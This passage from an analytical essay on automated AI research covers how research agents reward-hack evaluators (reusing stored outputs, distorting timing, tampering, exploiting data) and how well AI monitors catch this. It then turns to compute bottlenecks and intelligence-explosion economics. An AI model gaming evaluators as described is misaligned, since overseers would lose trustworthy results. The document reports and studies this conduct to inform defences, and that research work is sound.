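Adding combined features to the visible tests reduced the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help when the agent can do the work and lacks only the signal.

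A held-out test prevents hacking only if it also decides what the loop keeps. If the search for a C compiler had used the hidden scores, it would have preferred the genuine compiler, by 43% to zero. AIDE² does select on held-out scores, and there is some evidence of a wider benefit. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* reports that the research agent's hacking rate on unrelated kernel tasks fell from 55% to 32% over the run, although the loop never measured hacking. Weco's hand-built agent had a rate of 39%. With only 38 test cases, the gap between 32% and 39% is about three cases and could easily be chance. Weco also does not know which of the rewrites were responsible for the fall.

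The main drawback of a held-out test is the work of writing a second test that differs enough from the first. SpecBench has 2,783 hidden tests and 1,779 visible ones. The hidden test also becomes less useful if the loop consults it too often, and it is still only a proxy for the goal. Zhao and colleagues give an example of a test that misses part of the goal. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line compiler under human supervision, and it passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs but only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests. Almost all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, which the standard suite never checks.

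| Response | Best result | Where it fell short | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the instructions | o3 hacked three runs in ten instead of ten | 54% of BaitBench runs still hacked | Almost nothing |
| Read-only evaluator | Successful tampering fell from 50% of runs to zero | 57% of BaitBench runs hacked through the data | 25 to 31% more running time |
| Held-out test | Exposed the fake compiler | Can miss whatever its writers overlook | Writing and protecting a second test |

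The three responses address different problems, so a careful designer would use them all. Instructions may discourage shortcuts that nobody can block, a lock stops tampering, and a held-out test reveals much of what gets past both.

### Can people find the failures and patch them?

Many engineers would reply that these are ordinary bugs, and that once somebody notices an exploit, they can fix the evaluator and restart the loop. Thaman's results support this view, because simple precautions removed most exploits without reducing the amount of work completed.

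The startup Recursive has described patching on a larger scale. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) reported records on three benchmarks: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and speeding up GPU kernels. Recursive's system checks each result for reward hacks and chance variation before counting it as progress. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, the system tried to game all three benchmarks, especially the kernel benchmark, where some submissions reused stored outputs or distorted the timing. Recursive made its automated checks stricter as the search grew more capable.

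Recursive obtained records that passed its own checks, so patching can keep a loop useful, but the evaluator had changed by the end. Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026) described the system as having "no humans in the loop". That is a fair description of the search but not of the whole project, because by BestHub's account both AI and people helped develop the evaluator.

Evidence from the newest models is encouraging. Jaffe and Sherburn's auditor looked for reward hacking on TasteVal and flagged none of the official submissions from Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. These runs could last up to 120 hours, so hacking is not inevitable in long runs. SpecBench also found smaller gaps for stronger models, though no model's gap was zero.

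TasteVal's results may not generalize far. Each model had at most 48 chances to hack, from six runs of each of eight tasks, and zero hacks in 48 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the results partly to their careful design of the prompts and tasks. The models also had fewer opportunities to hack than most agents do, because a separate agent wrote the code.

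The auditor may have missed something as well. The October study by Li, Jin and colleagues measured how well AI monitors find hacks in 169 records of research runs, 41 with natural hacks and 128 with artificial ones. The median record had 264 commands, of which one was a hack. The monitors had to name the exact commands, and the score was

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

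The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an average precision of 70% (the share of flagged commands that really were hacks), a recall of 73% (the share of hacks that it flagged) and an $F_1$ of 65 out of 100. An auditor has an easier job if it only has to decide whether a run contains a hack. But the test may be missing the hacks that are hardest for AI to notice, because an AI screener picked out the candidates for the natural examples.

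Some monitors read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. In Thaman's study, 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was more efficient. A monitor that relied on these justifications would miss the other 28%.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (September 2026) is more pessimistic than TasteVal. This review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, concludes that exploits now involve more steps and that many look deliberate. Its evidence includes Thaman's 72%, but that figure comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, so it cannot show a trend in 2026. Both accounts could be right, since newer models may hack less often but in ways that are harder to spot.

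People may not foresee the next exploit, even when they supervise closely. Anthropic ran nine of its automated alignment researchers for five days, at a cost of about $18,000. On the weak-to-strong task, the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers had recovered 23% in seven days. Anthropic reported that the agents also hacked the task "in ways we did not anticipate".

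Patching therefore works, but somebody has to keep noticing and repairing faults in the evaluator while the loop runs, because a more capable search finds faults that an earlier one did not. If compute and initial design were enough, people could choose the test at the start and then leave. Without maintenance, the evaluator still determines which changes the loop keeps, but it becomes a less reliable guide to whether those changes are good.

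If AI agents could also write the new tests, maintenance might not need people. Li, Jin and colleagues tested this by having Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 build difficult benchmarks for research agents over ten rounds of revision. When the model chose its own subject, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the resulting benchmark, which made it too easy to be very useful. When the model was given a detailed human specification and a selection of source material, Opus 5 scored 65.9. An agent can make a benchmark harder by making its tasks impossible, so a separate AI reviewer checked each version and rejected some for faults such as leaked answers. The result without human help comes from a single run, and the team expects people's advantage to change as models improve.

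## Can more AI researchers make up for scarce experiments?

A laboratory that automated its research would no longer be short of researchers, but its many loops would all share the same stock of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, while leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more compute to run than today's systems, and that no compute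 is used to serve customers.

Experiments are harder to multiply than AI researchers, because each one occupies chips while it runs. If a laboratory had 10,000 times as much research labor but no extra compute for experiments, how much faster its research would go would depend on how far labor can replace experiments. Careful thought makes some experiments unnecessary, but other questions can be answered only by running one.

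### The ceiling that a fixed input creates

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$. Suppose compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, and a laboratory that wants the same research at the lowest cost uses 0.5% more compute per worker. The elasticity is then 0.5. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and at zero they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

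Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the standard formula for such cases, the constant-elasticity production function, to AI research:

$$F(K,L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $F$ is effective research effort, $K$ is research compute, $L$ is labor and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.

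Give the two inputs equal weights and start both at 1, so that output is also 1. Then hold compute at 1 and let labor grow. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the exponent on labor is negative, so the labor term shrinks toward zero and only the compute term remains:

$$F_{\max} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}} = 2^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

At an elasticity of 0.5 this is $2^1$, at 0.8 it is $2^4$, and at 0.9 it is $2^9$.

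| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labor | With 10,000 times | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 100 | No ceiling |

Raising the elasticity from 0.8 to 1 hardly changes what the first tenfold increase in labor achieves, but it makes a ninefold difference once labor has grown 10,000-fold. A laboratory could therefore get good results from its first AI researchers and still face a low limit on what adding more can achieve.

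The ceiling also depends on compute's weight, $\gamma$. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that compute makes up about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending. If companies spend efficiently, that share is also compute's weight at the starting point. With $\gamma = 2/3$, the ceilings of 2, 16 and 512 fall to 1.5, 5 and 38. Even at an elasticity of 1, 10,000 times the labor would raise output only about 22-fold instead of 100-fold.

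Researchers who work in parallel also duplicate one another's work, so Whitfill and Wu raise effort, $F$, to a power $\lambda$ of at most 1. If $\lambda$ were one-half, a sixteenfold rise in effort would only quadruple the pace at which algorithms improve.

### Where a laboratory's compute goes

Most of the compute that AI companies use for research and development does not train the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and that the final training runs for its released models cost about $500 million in total. For GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour.

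In Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

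The remainder paid for experiments at various scales, but also for generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. Nobody outside the companies knows how much went to each. The shares are also rough estimates. OpenAI's total comes from documents shown to investors before the year was over, and Epoch had to guess how many years the company had spread its research costs over. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

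Companies run so many experiments because a mistake in a large run is expensive. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, explained that a company wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a large run. Companies that follow the leaders should be able to copy some of the leaders' findings and use a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax's share fits this idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's.

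These shares show that a laboratory could gain little by diverting compute from final runs. If OpenAI had canceled all its final runs in 2024, it would have had only about 11% more compute for everything else. Customers use much more. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, so turning away every customer would have roughly doubled its R&D compute. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year, so turning away its customers would have increased its R&D compute by about two-thirds.

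In the production function, doubling experiment compute doubles the ceiling, from 16 to 32 at an elasticity of 0.8. This gain is useful but small compared with a 10,000-fold increase in labor, and AI researchers would need to run on some of the same chips. Buying more chips helps more. OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so experiment compute is fixed only over short periods or when something stops a company from expanding.

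### What four laboratories' choices reveal

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from past behavior. They assumed that a laboratory first decides how much research it wants and then chooses the cheapest mix of compute and staff. The production function then implies

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \sigma \ln\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where $H$ is human labor, $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of compute. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, a laboratory with an elasticity of 1 will double its compute per worker, and one with an elasticity of 2 will quadruple it. The elasticity is therefore the slope of a line through the data.

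The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Each observation is one laboratory in one year. The regressions use 27 observations, although the stated ranges add up to 25. Whitfill and Wu gave each laboratory its own baseline so lasting differences between companies would not affect the slope. They also assumed AI had contributed nothing to research labor before 2025.

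Few of these numbers come straight from company records. Staff counts come from PitchBook, a business database, and do not separate researchers from other employees. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu estimated the price of compute from GPU rental rates, adjusted for speed, and guessed which chips each company was using.

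Data on research compute was the hardest to find. Whitfill and Wu estimated the training compute of each laboratory's notable models and divided it by three, because The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Epoch's breakdown, by contrast, suggests about nine times as much spending outside the final training runs as on them. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, because it would move every point by the same distance and leave the slope unchanged. But if the true ratio changed over the decade, the estimates could be badly wrong.

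This baseline model gave an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, with equal weights, multiplying labor by 10,000 would multiply research effort by about 3,200, and a shortage of experiments would hardly matter.

Whitfill and Wu's second model starts from a different idea of what is scarce. A training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need trials close to the size of the largest training runs. The model therefore replaces research compute with the number of such trials that a laboratory can afford:

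$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

The factor $x$ measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small trials. If a trial at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, $x$ is 1,000. To estimate this model, Whitfill and Wu added training compute to the regression, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier-scale experiments.

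### How the same history gives two answers

Both results arise because wages became a smaller share of research costs. As a simplified example, if a unit of compute becomes ten times cheaper over some years while the largest training runs come to use a hundred times as much of it, the price of a frontier-scale experiment rises tenfold. Meanwhile, the laboratory spends a growing share of its budget on compute.

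The laboratory is spending a larger share of its money on compute, but whether this suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes or complements depends on how compute is measured. A unit of compute has become cheaper, and buyers spend a larger share on an input that gets cheaper when they can substitute it for others. If compute is measured by the number of frontier experiments it can run, it has become more expensive, and the larger share suggests that it is a complement the laboratory cannot do without.

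Chance errors are too small to explain the gap. Using the larger of Whitfill and Wu's two standard errors, a rough 95% range runs from 1.3 to 3.9 for the baseline model and from below zero to 0.7 for the frontier model. Even the top of the second range implies a ceiling of only about sixfold with equal weights. Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Version | Elasticity in the baseline model | Elasticity in the frontier model |
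|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute price calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for outside influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the elasticity in the fifth row is 0.89, which is below 1 rather than above it, although by only about one standard error. Error in the price of compute is worth taking seriously because better algorithms let the same chips do more research, so compute may have become cheaper in practice than rental rates suggest. The same rise in compute per worker would then be a response to a larger fall in price, which means a lower elasticity.

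The frontier model's result is weak for a different reason. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute in every year, so the number of frontier experiments in their data never changes, as they point out in a footnote. The model explains 98% of the variation in the data, but much of that fit is automatic because training compute appears on both sides of the regression. Once the regression controls for training compute, the estimate of $\sigma$ depends only on how staff numbers moved with relative prices.

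This also undermines one argument for preferring the frontier model. Whitfill and Wu reason that if the baseline model were right, adding training compute should not have changed its estimate. But they calculated research compute from training compute, so adding training compute would have changed the estimate even if the baseline model were right.

The sample is therefore good evidence that the answer depends on whether research needs compute in general or frontier-scale experiments in particular. It cannot establish which is true, or provide a reliable elasticity for calculating a ceiling. Staff, spending and training runs all grew together at the four companies, so it is hard to separate one cause from another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive.

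### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Before Whitfill and Wu's paper, the debate relied on numbers from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an elasticity of about 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of five- or sixfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that such numbers are a poor guide to AI research.

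One reason is that these estimates have to be extrapolated far beyond the data. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labor to capital often varies only about twofold, while automation could change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. That is a small sample of guesses, but a formula based on headcount leaves out this kind of gain.

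Forethought's more important argument is that laboratories need experiments rather than compute itself, and each experiment can come to require less compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many trials of models at a given level of capability. Researchers can also choose trials better and stop hopeless ones early. Jaffe and Sherburn provide some direct evidence for better choices. The best model they tested needed less than half as much experiment compute as the best human experts.

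A skeptic can answer that small, low-compute experiments do not help if only experiments near the frontier are informative. Forethought replies that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there was enough compute for fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did.

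This is a serious problem for the simplest form of the frontier model, but it does not show that progress would continue if compute stopped growing. Total compute rose enormously over the same ten years, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on that growth. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones, so researchers limited to small runs might have underrated it.

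Other evidence suggests that this pattern is common. Josephson reported in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (May 2025) that the algorithmic improvements that matter most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms for pretraining (the main pass over large amounts of text) cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale.

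However, researchers already use scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of small runs, to predict the performance of much larger ones. The improvements that Karpathy's loop found also carried over to a larger model, though both models were tiny by the standards of leading labs.

In Whitfill and Wu's terms, the disagreement is about whether AI researchers can raise $x$, the extrapolation factor. If $x$ stays constant, its size does not affect the elasticity. But if AI researchers could learn as much from trials half as large, the laboratory could run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, and the ceiling would double. A low elasticity would then be much less of an obstacle. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed because nobody knows whether the compute needed for experiments has to grow in line with the largest training runs.

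Forethought estimates that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32-fold or higher with equal weights. This estimate rests largely on a judgment, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below tenfold is implausible and one below thirtyfold is fairly implausible. Someone who finds a tenfold ceiling believable has little reason to accept the estimate. Forethought gives a 10 to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, better software could achieve the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year without new hardware. That forecast also depends on how progress feeds back into further progress.

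### Measuring it directly

Ho and Whitfill think theory and historical statistics have already yielded most of what they can, and that experiments are now the best way to learn more. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms. Random assignment would avoid the bias that arises if better researchers get larger budgets, as may happen inside companies. Ho and Whitfill also propose testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones, which would amount to measuring $x$.

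Cunningham and colleagues would vary labor as well as compute, but note that doing this with human teams is expensive. Using AI agents as the labor would be cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey's answers would be hard to interpret, because doubling one input gives similar results under the competing views. With equal weights, twice the labor raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, by 41% at 1, and by 47% at Whitfill and Wu's 2.58. Few managers could estimate their own progress that precisely. With a hundred times the labor, output would rise about twofold, tenfold or 35-fold at the same elasticities, and even a crude test should detect the difference. A company could run such a test with a hundred times as many AI agents, though it could not hire a hundred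 times as many people for one.

METR's agents stalled on the speedrun despite having plenty of GPUs. So if extra agents added little in an experiment with fixed compute, the cause could be either too few trials or the agents running out of ideas. Researchers would have to repeat the test with more compute to find out which, and repeat it again when a better model appeared.

Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to fully settle the question. Testing whether an algorithm still works at frontier scale requires a training run of that size, which few organizations can afford. Everyone else has to extrapolate from smaller runs, and the main dispute is over how reliable that extrapolation is.

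## Can capability keep growing on a fixed amount of compute?

A laboratory that cannot get more chips can still use the ones it has more efficiently. Karpathy's loop did this on a small scale, cutting a model's training time by 11% on the same eight GPUs. Such a loop mainly produces algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By their figures, the training compute needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 because of better algorithms.

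Multiplying efficiency by the hardware gives effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

A cap on chips or GPU-hours limits the amount of hardware but not how efficiently it is used. If efficiency doubles, 1,000 GPUs can train what 2,000 could train before. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given result in pretraining falls to a third every year. If that pace held during a five-year freeze on hardware, effective compute (hardware multiplied by efficiency) would still grow 243-fold. But the estimate comes from years in which hardware was growing quickly, and under a freeze the pace might stay the same, slow down or speed up.

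### When progress feeds on itself

Whether capability can keep growing on a fixed amount of compute depends on how strongly each improvement helps produce the next. Economists measure such effects with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If the elasticity is 0.5, raising the input by 1% raises output by 0.5%, and doubling the input raises output by about 41%.

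Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, $C$ the capability of the AI, and $\dot{A}$ the amount by which efficiency improves in a given time. Better algorithms affect further improvement by two routes. Directly, past discoveries can provide tools for new ones, or use up the easy ones. Indirectly, better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which then does better research. The strength of the indirect route is the product of its two steps, so the total elasticity is

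$$\mathcal{E} = \varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, and the other two terms follow the same pattern.

The growth rate of efficiency is $\dot{A}/A$. When $A$ rises by 1%, the top of this fraction rises by $\mathcal{E}$ percent and the bottom by 1%. If $\mathcal{E}$ is below 1, growth continues but slows. If it is 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, growth speeds up even though human labor and physical compute stay fixed, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

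With a constant elasticity, each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1-\mathcal{E}}$ times as long as the one before. At 0.7 that is 1.23 times as long, and at 1.3 it is 0.81 times as long. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| Total elasticity | Second doubling | Ten doublings in all | Twenty doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 years | 30 years | 273 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
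| 1.3 | 0.81 years | 4.7 years | 5.2 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain, so even the slowest case yields a large gain on fixed compute. In the fastest case, the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 0.81 times as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings would take 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3 years. No real system can become infinitely efficient, so the elasticity would have to fall before then.

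I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines leaves out this condition. Even with AI doing all the research, progress could slow down if each discovery made the next one hard enough to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct route alone has an elasticity well below 1, and steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

### A threshold of 15%

To estimate whether AI research has crossed the line, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

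$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

$R$ is total research effort, which combines people, AI researchers and experiments. The first factor, the return to research, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort if progress has been steady. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which gives a return of 1.

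The last factor is how much capability responds to efficiency. They measure capability as the exponential of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across past models, each doubling of training compute came with about 4.5 more points, which makes the elasticity 6.5. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of points.

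The middle factor must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one more point on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

For the actual figure they use a rough calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, this is

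$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9% a point. At the threshold, each doubling of efficiency would double research effort, which is just enough to keep the next doubling on schedule. At 9% a point, it raises research effort by only about 48%. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold.

Several of these numbers are weak. Engineers reported the fourfold gain in the documentation for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2 to 4% per point. Engineers' productivity is also an incomplete measure of research effort, which depends on experiments too.

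The return to research could be wrong in either direction. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers, so the growth of research effort is partly a guess. Estimates of the growth in efficiency differ even more. Keeping the other numbers fixed, the threshold moves as follows:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
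|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining at small scale | 0.4 | 42% |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All of training | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9% and the conclusion reverses. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for establishing that the loop is too weak.

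The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the return has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In one comparison by Anthropic, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If productivity had doubled over just the last four of the 16 points, for example, the recent return would be 17% a point, enough to cross the threshold.

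### If AI did all the research

The calibration describes a period when people still did most of the work. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen once AI did all of it and hardware stayed fixed. They define $r$ as the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research effort behind it doubles. Any improvement counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many AI researchers would. Each doubling of software therefore doubles the research labor, and progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1.

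They illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months, and the four copies after that need 4.5 months to write the 18 papers for the third. Each doubling takes longer even though the number of copies keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second requires three papers and takes a month and a half, and the total time for all the doublings converges to eight months.

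$r$ and total elasticity are on different scales, although both have their threshold at 1. If parallel researchers do not duplicate one another's work, each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the last. An $r$ of 0.7 therefore makes each doubling take 35% longer than the last, whereas a total elasticity of 0.7 makes it take 23% longer.

Historical estimates of $r$ include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software was about 1 to 4, which they lowered to about 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing. They put the chance of self-sustaining acceleration at 30 to 60% if people did not intervene to prevent it.

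Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, show how much judgment goes into such an estimate. They start from image recognition, where the data are best, and adjust the number five times:

| Step | Estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after pretraining, through fine-tuning and tools | 4 |
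| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to invent algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns decline by 2030 as the easier ideas run out | 1.2 |

The final figure has a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Rejecting one upward step in the estimate, or making one downward step smaller, can easily move the figure to the other side of 1. The historical data therefore do little to settle whether capability can keep growing on a fixed amount of compute.

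Progress could still be fast with a value below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling after full automation took a month and $r$ were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They estimate that hardware and software together now produce roughly that much improvement each year, but this gain would come when AI could already run its own research. Freezing hardware at that point would slow the loop, but not soon enough to give people much time.

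Training time is another obstacle. A frontier model can take months to train, and the loop gains little from a discovery until a new model uses it. Eth and Davidson reply that laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. However, the part used to shorten runs could not also increase capability, so the acceleration would be weaker.

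### More copies or more skills?

Counting every improvement as extra copies implies that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore distinguishes efficiency (the research output AI gets per unit of compute on tasks it can do) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all).

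Self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to learn new tasks and to run on less compute, both at a fast enough rate. If AI needs less compute but learns no new tasks, the tasks left to people limit progress. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, an unlimited supply of AI labor that could do half of all research tasks would raise research output only about sixfold. If AI learns new tasks but needs as much compute to run as before, the same compute has to cover more tasks, so each gets less.

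The two conditions are

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1$$

where $g_R$ is the growth rate of research labor and $g_\nu$ the growth rate of efficiency. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research labor about 2.4-fold, so $r_E$ is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

The capability condition uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon grows at rate $g_h$ and has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software ($s$) and the rest to more compute. The parameter $k$ describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. At its central value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The parameter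 $\sigma$ measures how easily one research task can replace another. Together these make $r_C$ about 3.5, well above the threshold.

Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli notes that the 49% depends on input ranges chosen to span the published estimates, so it is not a probability. The ranking of the two conditions is more reliable, and it suggests that a deliberate limit would work best on efficiency. In this model, lowering the return on efficiency by about 6% would prevent acceleration. But published estimates of how fast efficiency grows differ by an order of magnitude, so nobody could tell whether such a limit had been reached.

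The compute in Tadepalli's model only runs AI researchers. The model leaves out shortages of experiments and the need for larger training runs, either of which could stop acceleration even when both conditions hold. It could also underestimate the loop, because AI never does every research task in the model and better-than-human judgment counts only as extra efficiency.

### One part that does not improve

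All of these conditions describe a moment, and an elasticity above 1 today can fall below it later. One reason is that AI may improve some parts of the process much faster than others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, with efficiencies $A_1$ and $A_2$, whose compute costs add up:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If two processes each use half of the compute and AI makes the second ten times as efficient, the same work takes 55% of the compute it did before. If AI makes the second a thousand times as efficient, the work still takes just over 50%. Overall efficiency cannot more than double unless the first process also improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to produce "growth spurts" of this kind, most likely in work that takes little compute to check, such as making models run faster, rather than in the design of new architectures.

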